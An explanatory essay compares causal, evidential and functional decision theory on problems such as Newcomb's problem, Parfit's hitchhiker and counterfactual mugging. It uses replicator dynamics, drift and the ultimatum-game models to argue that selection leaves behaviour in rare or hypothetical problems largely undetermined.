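# Why selection leaves behaviour in rare or hypothetical decision problems undetermined

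## Three decision theories, the problems that divide them, and what selection does

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. *A* decision theory is a particular rule for choosing. Under the leading rules, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total, called its expected utility. The rules differ in which probabilities they use. Three of them are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and the more recent functional decision theory (FDT).

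The three theories usually agree on ordinary choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. They disagree on a family of unusual problems, most of which involve a copy of the agent or a predictor, meaning an agent or process that acts on a forecast of someone else's choice. Philosophers have argued about these problems from intuition since Robert Nozick published the most famous one in 1969, but have settled little. Another approach is to put agents with different rules into a world that rewards some choices and punishes others, and see which rules spread. Whether that could work depends on exactly where the rules differ and what makes a rule spread.

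### The three theories

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared core in one line. For an agent who has observed x, the expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of

P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

where U(o) is the value of the outcome to the agent and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. All the trouble sits in the hooked arrow. When an agent imagines doing something, what should it hold fixed and what should it allow to vary?

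Under EDT the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken, which means the a that maximises

E(U | act = a, observation = x).

Under CDT the agent chooses the action whose causal effects are best in expectation:

E(U | do(act = a), observation = x).

The "do" is an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent sets its act directly, recomputes the act's causal effects, and leaves everything else as it was. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues against CDT but describes it as probably the most popular version of expected utility maximisation.

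An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two formulas differ. A woman may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If an onlooker learns that she took the $1, he should suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby buys $1 bills for $1,000. That inference from the evidence is sound, but it is a bad guide to what would happen if she took the $1 without knowing of any such man. She would then be $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100.

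FDT keeps the idea of intervening but moves the point of intervention. The agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. ("Procedure" covers whatever in an agent produces its choices: an explicit theory, a habit, a trained network.) The formula is

E(U | do(output of the procedure on x = a)).

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one of them correctly showing a number other than 7336, we should imagine the other showing that number too. If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one does not change the colour of the other. An FDT agent treats an accurate forecast of its choice like the matching sum, and a mere statistical correlate of its choice like the matching colour.

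Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody can yet say how an agent would find out which things depend on its procedure in this wider, partly logical way. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make the same criticism in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, and note that for CDT one can at least describe a randomised experiment that would supply the knowledge an agent needs.

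The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. CDT and EDT agents update their beliefs on x and then compare actions. In the FDT formula, x only identifies which of the agent's possible outputs is at issue, and the agent evaluates that output using the beliefs it had before observing x. This kind of choice is *updateless*, meaning that the agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its present observations. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including situations it never meets.

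In 1994 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that agents should select the best policy rather than the best single action. MacDermott and colleagues count this as almost the same idea as what came to be called updateless decision theory, which Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In Dai's version, an AI's decision algorithm is a program S that receives a string X, containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai proposed that S should consider the possible worlds it has preferences about, also treated as programs, work out what in them depends on its answer to X, and return the Y that makes those programs run best overall by its preferences. A world that X rules out still counts if anything in it depends on what S returns for X. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a simpler version, in which the agent does whatever its earlier self would have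 committed to do, with the caveat that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all the possible situations.

### Where CDT stands alone

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They know they reason alike, and neither can influence the other.

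A CDT agent defects because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin defects for the same reason, and they get $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates. An FDT agent cooperates because she takes herself to be settling the output of a procedure that both of them run. Cooperating can still be the better choice when the twin is an imperfect copy. Suppose the twin's choice matches hers with probability p, and she uses that probability to calculate the value of each option. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × p and defecting is worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p), so cooperating is worth more once p exceeds 0.5005.

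Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published, has the same structure, as David Lewis pointed out in 1979. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has since left, and the agent may now take both boxes or only B.

For an EDT agent, taking B alone has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. An FDT agent gets the same figures by treating the forecast as a second run of her own decision procedure, carried out by the predictor. A CDT agent reasons that B is already full or empty, that his choice cannot change which, and that both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than B alone, so he takes both and usually finds B empty.

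Defenders of CDT have long answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. Some problems can indeed be built to reward silly rules. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who enriches only agents who pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. But they think Newcomb's problem is fairer, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however the agent arrives at the choice. Anyone can get the reward by being predictably a one-boxer. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though a committed two-boxer will say that being such a person is different from choosing well.

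### Where FDT stands alone

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. The prediction has to be about that case. If it were simply about what the agent will do, an agent who takes one box if and only if the million is missing would make every prediction false, and the problem would contradict itself by assuming an accurate predictor.

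Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents take both, because they can see the million, their choice gives no further evidence about it, and $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only B. She reasons that the predictor forecast what her procedure outputs when she sees a full box, and that if this output were "take both", she would very probably be looking at an empty box. With 99% accuracy, an agent with the FDT policy expects $990,010 and an agent who would take both expects $11,000. Many people still find it perverse to walk away from $1,000 in plain sight. Yet CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance to taking only B if they could.

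Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure but tends to provoke the opposite intuition. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she will almost certainly rescue it. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, payers lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for refusers.

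Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains why some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both transparent boxes. The box problem brings to mind money left on a table, while the driver problem brings to mind a corpse. Refusing to pay the driver also means cheating someone who saved your life, which has nothing to do with decision theory.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a perfectly trustworthy predictor called Omega, which tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only when Omega asks for the money, and will never see Omega again.

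Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they have updated on tails, while an updateless agent has not updated and pays. Dai writes the case as a small program (with the sides of the coin swapped) in which one branch calls the agent's algorithm and the other calls Omega's prediction of that algorithm. In this version, paying is the better policy even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as being a payer raises the chance of getting the $10,000 after heads by more than one percentage point.

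People who accept FDT's answer in the hitchhiker case often balk at this one, because here the agent who pays knows for certain that she is on the losing branch. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records Yudkowsky's observation that people's answers depend on the framing, and that most say yes if Omega is a regular feature of the world that keeps making such offers. A commenter on Nesov's post raised a different worry with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is the better policy only while q is below about one third. The usual reply is that Nesov's problem includes Omega but not No-mega. That is fair for the problem as stated, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that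 the best policy depends on which predictors an agent should expect to meet.

### The smoking case, and the table

EDT alone is supposed to go wrong when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The textbook EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she will get the cancer. On the simplest model, where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, her expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking.

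Many defenders of EDT reject this verdict. According to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who feels the urge to smoke already has whatever evidence smoking would give her about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. A drawback is that the same reasoning can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion, and the EDT agent in the example must hold false beliefs about people like herself. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

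They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail. An honest predictor learns whether an agent's house has a termite infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is clean, so an EDT agent pays, even if she knows her own urges perfectly. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites, so CDT and FDT agents refuse and never lose the $1,000. This is a much stronger case against EDT than the smoking one, although it is no less contrived.

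| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes full | take both boxes | take both boxes | take one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
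| Smoking case | smoke | abstain (disputed) | smoke |

The table could have more columns. FDT combines updatelessness with an unusual notion of dependence, and MacDermott and colleagues separate the two and recombine them with the older theories. An updateless CDT agent takes one box in both Newcomb problems, because its policy exists before the predictor studies it and so causes the forecast. It still defects against its copy, because it does not cause the copy's policy. An updateless EDT agent agrees with FDT in the copy dilemma and in both Newcomb problems. FDT therefore differs from the older theories in the transparent Newcomb problem because it is updateless, not because of its notion of dependence.

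### What selection does

Selection is any process that makes procedures more common according to the payoffs their bearers receive. Examples include natural selection, people copying their successful neighbours, and the training of a neural network, which strengthens whatever earned a high score. The fitness of a procedure is the expected rate at which it is copied or retained.

The textbook rule is short. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a type that makes up a share p of the population in one generation has in the next the share

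p′ = p × W / W̄

where W is the type's fitness and W̄ the average fitness of the whole population. A type that does better than average grows and a type that does worse shrinks, in proportion to the gap. Taylor and Jonker put the same idea into continuous time in 1978, and the result goes by the name of replicator dynamics.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the players are not copies of each other, members of a large population meet at random. A defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector. Fitness equals payoff. If half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, so the overall average is 2.25. The cooperators' share falls from a half to 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, which is a third. A generation later it is about 18%, and it keeps falling towards zero. This result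 depends on random meeting, because cooperators would have higher fitness if they met one another more often than chance allows.

In this rule, W depends on what a procedure's users earned, not on their reasons. Two procedures that earn the same therefore have the same fitness, however differently they work inside, and selection does not favour one over the other. Their shares change only by drift, meaning by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game with four strategies, two that always earn 1 and two that always earn one half. Selection eliminates the two that earn one half. The proportions of the other two drift, and selection favours no particular mixture of them.

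Drift can also affect what selection does later. In another game from the same article, two players who both use a strategy S1 earn 2 each, and every other pairing earns each player 1. In a population that uses only S2, a single S1 mutant earns the same as everyone else, so selection neither helps nor hinders it. The advantage of S1 is still hypothetical at this point, because it depends on two S1 players meeting. If chance produces a second S1 player and the two meet, they earn more than average and S1 can take over.

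Policies consist largely of facts of that kind. A policy covers every situation an agent might face, but payoffs come only from the situations that arise, so a problem that almost no agents meet affects almost no agents' payoffs. Each verdict in the table is part of a policy. Some verdicts concern problems that agents might plausibly meet in some rough form, such as dealing with someone who thinks as they do or with a driver who can read a face. Others require a near-perfect forecaster who shows her forecast before the agent chooses, or a coin toss that would have made the agent rich if it had landed the other way. If selection acts on payoffs received, which rows of the table can it affect?

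## The argument that rare problems escape selection

One answer is that selection can affect very few of the rows on which the theories disagree, because most of them describe problems that hardly anyone meets. This argument often comes up in online discussions of decision theory, usually in a single sentence. Set out in full, it has five steps and a conclusion.

1. Selection changes how common a procedure is only through the payoffs that its bearers receive.
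2. Agents receive payoffs only from the problems they meet, so a problem contributes to a procedure's fitness in proportion to how often its bearers meet that problem.
3. CDT, EDT and FDT agents choose alike in common problems and differ mainly in rare ones.
4. The three procedures therefore differ very little in fitness, or not at all.
5. When procedures differ that little in fitness, chance and copying errors decide which of them becomes common.

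The conclusion is that selection does not determine how agents behave in the problems on which the three theories differ, and so does not determine which theory they follow.

The claim about payoffs in step 1 is close to a definition of selection, and step 2 adds little to it. Most of the dispute is over step 3, which is an empirical claim. Someone who sees every dealing with a shrewd judge of character as a weak form of Parfit's hitchhiker will say that people meet such problems every week. The argument also assumes that behaviour in rare problems can vary while behaviour in common ones stays the same. If rules learned in common problems carry over to rare ones, selection might settle the rare cases indirectly.

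This conclusion does not imply that selection favours CDT, or that the three theories are equally good. One of them could be the right account of rational choice even if no process had ever rewarded anyone for following it.

### Frequency times stakes

Let f_k be the average number of times that a life includes problem k, and let V_k(π) be the average payoff that policy π earns each time. If payoffs simply add up, the fitness of the policy is

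W(π) = Σ f_k × V_k(π)

where the sum runs over all problems. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, that make the same choices everywhere except in one rare problem, r. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

W(π₁) − W(π₂) = f_r × [V_r(π₁) − V_r(π₂)].

The difference in fitness is the frequency of the problem times what is at stake in it. In the rule p′ = p × W / W̄, this makes the share p of agents with policy π₁ change in one generation by

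p(1 − p) × f_r × [V_r(π₁) − V_r(π₂)] / W̄.

When f_r is zero, the expression is zero regardless of the value in the brackets. If nobody ever faces Newcomb's problem, all policies for responding to it are equally fit, including taking one box and taking both.

In problems with predictors, the count of encounters has to begin before the forecast, so that V_r(π) averages over everything the predictor might do in response to π. If we counted only the times an agent stands in front of two full boxes, the formula would seem to favour two-boxers, who earn $1,000 more than one-boxers each time. But the policy affects how often that happens. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers see two full boxes 99 times in 100 and two-boxers see them once in 100. A committed two-boxer need not object to this way of counting, since it only tracks who gets copied and is not advice to an agent already facing the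 boxes.

Both factors in the formula are familiar from the study of real organisms. Bullock and Todd point out in *Made to Measure* that some decision problems occur much more often than others and that some matter much more. There is also genetic evidence that frequency of use affects the strength of selection. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* compares genes that are active throughout the microbe's life cycle with genes that seem to be active only under certain conditions. Selection should be weaker on the second group, and those genes do vary more between individuals. This evidence concerns genes rather than choices, but the same logic applies to any trait that only sometimes makes a difference.

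### How rare is too rare?

How rare a problem must be before selection leaves the choice to chance depends on the other quantities. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates of how often anyone meets a predictor.

Suppose an agent earns 100,000 over its life from ordinary problems, and a fraction f of lives also includes one transparent Newcomb problem. The opaque-box amount, here in plain view, is 10,000 and the smaller amount is 1,000. These values come from Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a simulation in which agents with different decision theories compete. The predictor is 99% accurate. One-boxers find the large box full 99% of the time and fall back on the 1,000 otherwise, so on average they earn

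0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910.

Two-boxers earn

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = 1,100.

The difference is 8,810. Measured against ordinary earnings of 100,000 and multiplied by the frequency, it gives one-boxers a relative advantage of about 0.088f.

In a population of 10,000 of these agents, half of them one-boxers, the luck of who gets copied would shift the one-boxers' share by about half a percentage point in a typical generation, even if both types were equally fit. If f is one in 900, the one-boxers' advantage is about one in 10,000, and selection raises their share by only 0.0025 points per generation, some 200 times less. But chance changes partly cancel, while selection always pushes the same way. Over 10,000 generations, the chance changes would add up to something like 50 points and the push from selection to 25. Because the two effects are then of similar size, biologists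 use 1/N, the reciprocal of the population size, as a rough boundary. Selection controls the outcome when the advantage is well above it, and drift, the effect of chance, dominates when the advantage is well below it.

The boundary between chance and selection is gradual. If one-boxers start as half the population, the probability that they eventually take over is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−Ns)), where N is the population size and s is their relative advantage. This is a standard approximation from the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

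| Lives that include the problem | One-boxers' advantage | Chance that one-boxers take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 | 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.0003 | 95% |
| 1 in 900 | 0.0001 | 73% |
| 1 in 9,000 | 0.00001 | 52% |
| none | 0 | 50% |

If only one life in 9,000 includes a meeting with the predictor, one-boxers and two-boxers are almost equally likely to prevail under selection, even though a one-boxer who meets the predictor earns nine times as much as a two-boxer who does.

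The threshold also depends on population size. With ten million agents, drift would swamp the advantage only if fewer than about one life in 900,000 included the problem. On drift alone, then, the argument is rather weak for very large populations. But the relevant size is the *effective* size, the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast, and this can be far below the headcount. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* puts the boundary for humans and chimpanzees at about one in 10,000, the same as in the example. It estimates that each species has accumulated some 140,000 slightly harmful mutations that selection would have removed in mice and rats.

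Copying errors raise the threshold further. Suppose one in every 1,000 offspring of one-boxers is a two-boxer and the reverse error never happens. One-boxers then die out, however large the population, unless their advantage exceeds one in 1,000, which requires more than one life in 88 to include the problem. If errors are equally common in both directions, neither type dies out in a large population, but selection gives one-boxers only a modest majority. They settle at about 62% of the population if one life in 88 includes the problem, and at about 51% if one in 900 does.

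When selection is this weak, the direction of the errors matters a good deal. *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks by Fluctuating Selection and Intrinsic Constraints* explains that the kinds of mutation that arise more often are also established more often by drift. In that study's simulations, however, selection had much more effect than drift when the optimum it favoured fluctuated only mildly, so complex gene networks may evolve through drift alone only under limited conditions.

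A more elaborate procedure may also take more time and effort to run, because the agent has to work out where else its decision procedure is being run or predicted. The agent makes this effort in every life but benefits from it only in a fraction f of them. If the effort reduces ordinary earnings by 1%, the procedure gives a net benefit only when more than about one life in nine includes the problem. If the reduction is 0.1%, the figure is again one life in 88.

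Below these frequencies, selection may still determine the outcome. In a large enough population, it removes the more demanding procedure for reasons unrelated to boxes, and the less demanding one remains, along with its behaviour in rare problems. The penalty falls on elaborate reasoning rather than on one-boxing itself, since an unreflective habit of leaving small sums behind would get the same 9,910 from the predictor.

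### Seldom met, met too late, and never met

A problem may be called rare because agents seldom meet it, because they meet it only when their fate no longer affects copying, or because it is purely hypothetical. To distinguish these cases, the formula needs another factor, c_r, which is the extent to which a payoff received in problem r turns into extra copies. The pressure on behaviour in that problem is then f_r × c_r × [V_r(π₁) − V_r(π₂)].

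When agents seldom meet a problem, f_r is small but positive, and high stakes can make up for it. If the sums in the boxes were a hundred times larger, a problem met a hundred times less often would exert the same selection pressure. The post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* tells a version of the hitchhiker story in which rescue costs one cent. Even with stakes this lopsided, it concludes only that a disposition to pay is an advantage for a mind that is *likely* to meet such dilemmas.

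There is also a limit to how far high stakes can make up for rarity, because an agent can lose no more than everything it has. Suppose Parfit's driver meets agents at the start of their lives, so that an agent left in the desert loses its entire lifetime payoff of 100,000, while rescue costs 1,000. If the driver is 99% accurate, payers who meet her average 98,010 and refusers 1,000. Payers therefore have an overall advantage of about 0.97f, where f is the fraction of lives that include the driver. In a population of 10,000, drift outweighs even this advantage when f is below about 1 in 9,700, which is roughly when fewer than one agent per generation meets her.

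Gains have no such ceiling, but they affect selection only when someone receives them. If one life in a billion includes an enormous prize for one-boxers, the prize comes up once every 100,000 generations on average in a population of 10,000. Starting from an even split between one-boxers and two-boxers, drift alone eliminates one of the two types in about 14,000 generations. The population may therefore consist entirely of one type by the time the prize arrives.

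If the environment stays the same and the population is large, selection can still shape behaviour in rare problems, given enough time. *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* discusses gene variants that make no difference in one environment and some difference in another. The variant that is fitter on average eventually takes over, even if it makes little difference in most places.

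Some problems may be common and important but come too late in life for selection to act on them. A predictor might offer her boxes only to people who have finished having children and will share nothing with their relatives. Even if everyone who lived long enough met her and the sums were huge, c_r would be zero for genetic inheritance. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain ageing. According to *Speciation and the developmental alarm clock*, individuals' reproductive value declines after maturity, so selection acts more weakly on harmful mutations that affect adults than on those that affect embryos and juveniles.

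Whether a payoff comes too late to affect copying depends on the copying process. If young people imitate rich old people, payoffs received in old age still affect copying. Once developers finish training a neural network, it is in a similar position to the retired box-chooser, unless its performance in use influences which networks they build next.

If a problem is purely hypothetical, f_r is exactly zero, so no finite prize affects selection. But an act that never happens can still affect what does happen, which makes it easy to misjudge which problems are purely hypothetical. If Parfit's driver leaves a refuser in the desert, the refuser never reaches the cash machine and so never actually refuses to pay, but he dies because the driver predicted that he would. The test is whether anything the agent actually encounters depends on what the agent would have done. If nothing does, the behaviour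 is neutral and may drift.

### Unreached points in a game

Evolutionary game theorists encountered this kind of drift in the 1980s. They had defined a strategy as evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot spread in a population where everyone else plays that strategy. More exactly, the established strategy must earn more against itself than the mutant earns against it. If those two payoffs are equal, the established strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against another mutant.

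The definition worked well for games in which all players make a single choice at the same time. In *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983), Reinhard Selten applied it to extensive games, in which players move in turn along a branching tree. Play follows one path through the tree and leaves other points unreached. A mutant that would behave differently only at an unreached point earns the same as everyone else in every pairing. The tie-breaker is therefore also tied, and the established strategy fails the test. As a result, some sensible models of animal conflict have a plausible solution but no stable strategy when the definition is applied directly.

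Selten addressed this by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes, so that play sometimes reaches every point in the tree. He looked for strategies that are stable in these slightly disturbed games, then took the limit as mistakes became vanishingly rare. In the formula, this means making every f_r positive and then shrinking it towards zero. The resulting strategies prescribe behaviour even at points that players almost never reach, because in this idealised setting any selection pressure is enough, however slight. With drift or copying error, selection determines behaviour at those points only if players' mistakes are frequent enough for the pressure to outweigh these effects.

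*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analyses a case of this sort, the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer the minimum. Game theorists call that outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is best at every point in the game, reached or not. But real people often refuse low offers, and proposers often offer half.

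In the model, 40 units are at stake. Each proposer has a fixed offer from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum she will accept. Any pair of matching numbers is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but only an offer of 1 with a minimum of 1 is subgame-perfect. Large populations of proposers and responders meet at random, and the share x of each strategy changes at the rate

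(1 − δ) × x × (W − W̄) + δ × (θ − x).

The first term is ordinary selection, and the second is noise from the fraction δ of learners who confuse the game with another and adopt a strategy at random. Each of these learners adopts any given strategy with probability θ, here 1 in 40.

Starting from an even mixture of strategies, the populations rarely reached the subgame-perfect outcome unless responders were much less noisy than proposers. Without noise, nearly all proposers ended up offering 9. Offers were 7 when the two populations were equally noisy, and 9 when responders were ten times noisier than proposers. The offer fell to 2 or 3 when responders were a tenth as noisy as proposers, and to 1 when they were a hundredth as noisy.

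Gale and colleagues argue that responders will tend to be noisier than proposers, because people take less care when little is at stake, and a responder loses little by refusing a tiny offer. When they made noise depend on the stakes, all 16 settings they reported led to offers of 9, and responders ended up between two and about three and a half times as noisy as proposers. Almost no one refused an offer in these final states, but enough responders would have refused a lower offer to keep proposers from making one.

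Gale and colleagues then analysed a smaller game that shows why this happens. A proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2 and which the responder always accepts, or a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses, both get nothing. Let x be the share of proposers who offer high, and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. Without noise, y changes at the rate

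y(1 − y)(1 − x).

This is the frequency-times-stakes formula again. The factor (1 − x) is the frequency of low offers, and the stake does not appear because it equals 1. Once every proposer offers high, there is no selection pressure on how responders would treat a low offer. Proposers do better by offering high as long as 3y is less than 2, that is, as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept the low offer.

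Noise has two opposing effects here. Confused proposers make a few low offers, and these give responders a reason to accept. Confused responders choose at random, which drags y back towards one half. When noise is slight and most proposers offer high, the two effects balance if

δ₂ / δ₁ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

where δ₁ is the proposers' noise and δ₂ the responders'. For y between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is never less than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no balance is possible, and the population slides to the subgame-perfect outcome. Above that ratio there is a stable state in which nearly all proposers offer high. With responders ten times noisier, about 53% would accept a low offer and 47% would refuse. Only the ratio of the noise levels matters, so this holds even when both are minute.

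The simple argument about rare problems leaves out a feedback in this model. Low offers are rare because many responders would refuse them, and that rarity is in turn why many would refuse. A problem's frequency can thus depend on how agents would behave in it. Blackmail may work the same way. Blackmailers who learn that few people pay will stop writing letters. Payers and refusers then earn the same, so the number of potential payers can drift upwards until blackmail is profitable again.

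Gale and colleagues use the argument about rare problems to explain why people "leave money on the table", for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never revisit. They argue that the sums are too small and the situation too rare for evolutionary pressure to remove the habit in a noisy environment.

The result has limits that also apply to the argument. If the proposer's payoff from an accepted low offer is 5 instead of 3, the minigame reaches the subgame-perfect outcome whatever the relative noise, unless confused responders have a strong tendency to refuse. The result also requires agents to respond gradually to differences in payoff. If every responder immediately switched to any slightly better option, a trickle of low offers would be enough to make them all accept. Selection by a very sensitive optimiser would therefore leave much less undetermined than selection by imitation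 does. Gale and colleagues also expect random shocks to lead to the subgame-perfect outcome in what they call the ultralong run, which they consider too long to matter for laboratory experiments.

A more damaging criticism comes from Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), who in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* trace the generous offers mainly to bias in the mutations. In the original model a mutant can have any strategy from 1 to 40 with equal probability, so when selection has pushed the population towards low numbers, the average mutant has a higher one. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small changes from the parent's strategy, similar offers required much more mutation, in one example a rate of 0.75 instead of 0.15. They also found that when mutation is rare, the original model has several possible end states, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

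The model also does not match how people behave. It predicts that the lowest acceptance thresholds are the most common and higher ones steadily rarer, but laboratory experiments do not show that pattern. Real refusals probably have some benefit that the model leaves out. For instance, if proposers can find out beforehand how little a responder will accept, a reputation for refusing low offers brings better ones. In that case selection acts on the refusals, and drift is the wrong explanation for them.

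This criticism undermines the ultimatum model as an account of human fairness much more than it undermines the argument about rare problems. It even sharpens that argument by showing that where selection is weak, the resulting behaviour depends heavily on which variants arise. Akdeniz and van Veelen also studied a related model with 100 agents, weak selection and infrequent mutation. Over time the average offer and the average threshold drifted over the whole range, yet at almost any moment nearly all the agents behaved alike. So if every member of some population would take both transparent boxes, their agreement would be poor evidence that selection had favoured two-boxing.

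## Why common problems do not single out one theory

Everyone has relatives, and dealing with a relative is a little like playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In that problem, EDT and FDT recommend cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. Even so, selection for cooperating with near copies doesn't single out EDT or FDT, because it rewards the cooperation itself, and agents can come to cooperate in many ways. It therefore need not spread either theory's verdicts on rarer problems, such as one with a predictor and transparent boxes.

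### A planet of near copies

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines a planet where near copies of agents regularly appear and play cooperation games with one another. The more an agent earns, the more copies of it appear. Agents who cooperate with close copies, and defect against agents whose choices are unrelated to theirs, earn more than causal agents who always defect, so they multiply. Earth is somewhat like this planet, since reproduction and upbringing produce rough copies of people. Oesterheld concludes that evolution favours agents who take *some* considerations of this kind into account, which is weaker than claiming that it favours EDT or FDT.

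A donation game shows how large the effect is. Each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3, and they choose at the same moment. With probability r the partner makes the same move, because it is a near copy. Otherwise it moves independently and cooperates with probability q. A cooperator then earns on average

3 × [r + (1 − r)q] − 1

and a defector earns 3 × (1 − r)q. The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperating pays when 3r exceeds 1, however the rest of the population behaves.

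At r = 0.5, cooperating is worth an extra 0.5 per game. Suppose each agent plays once, also earns 1 from other sources, and lives in a population where 1% cooperate. Cooperators earn 1.515 and defectors 1.015, so the cooperators' share rises to nearly 1.5% after one generation and keeps rising.

This common problem does rule out self-interested CDT agents who have made no commitments. They defect here, as they do against an exact copy, and selection removes them.

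### Five ways of cooperating

At least five procedures cooperate in the same game at r = 0.5.

1. An EDT agent cooperates as she does against an exact copy, because her expected payoff is 0.5 higher if she does.
2. An FDT agent also counts a gain of 0.5, provided that a shared procedure is what makes the two moves match.
3. A CDT agent who bound himself to cooperate *before* the copying took place has caused his later copies to cooperate too. He made the commitment because it would raise his own payoff by 0.5 per game.
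4. A CDT agent who values a copy's welfare as much as her own pays 1 to give 3 to someone who is a copy half the time. That is worth 1.5 to her, and she need not believe anything about matching moves.
5. An agent who follows a fixed norm, such as "help the people you grew up with", cooperates without calculating anything.

All five make the same move in every game, so they have the same payoffs and the same fitness. Selection drives out the defectors and leaves the proportions of the five to drift. If thinking itself reduces fitness, selection slightly favours the norm, which requires the least thinking.

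One could add a sixth. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2013) covers which preferences evolve when people cannot see one another's preferences and like tends to meet like. Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* maximises a mixture of her own payoff and the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. If she puts weight k on the second, cooperating in the donation game is worth 3k − 1 more to her than defecting. They find that how strongly like meets like determines the evolutionarily stable weight. When k equals r, her condition for cooperating is the one that maximises fitness, although she need not think that her choice is evidence of anything.

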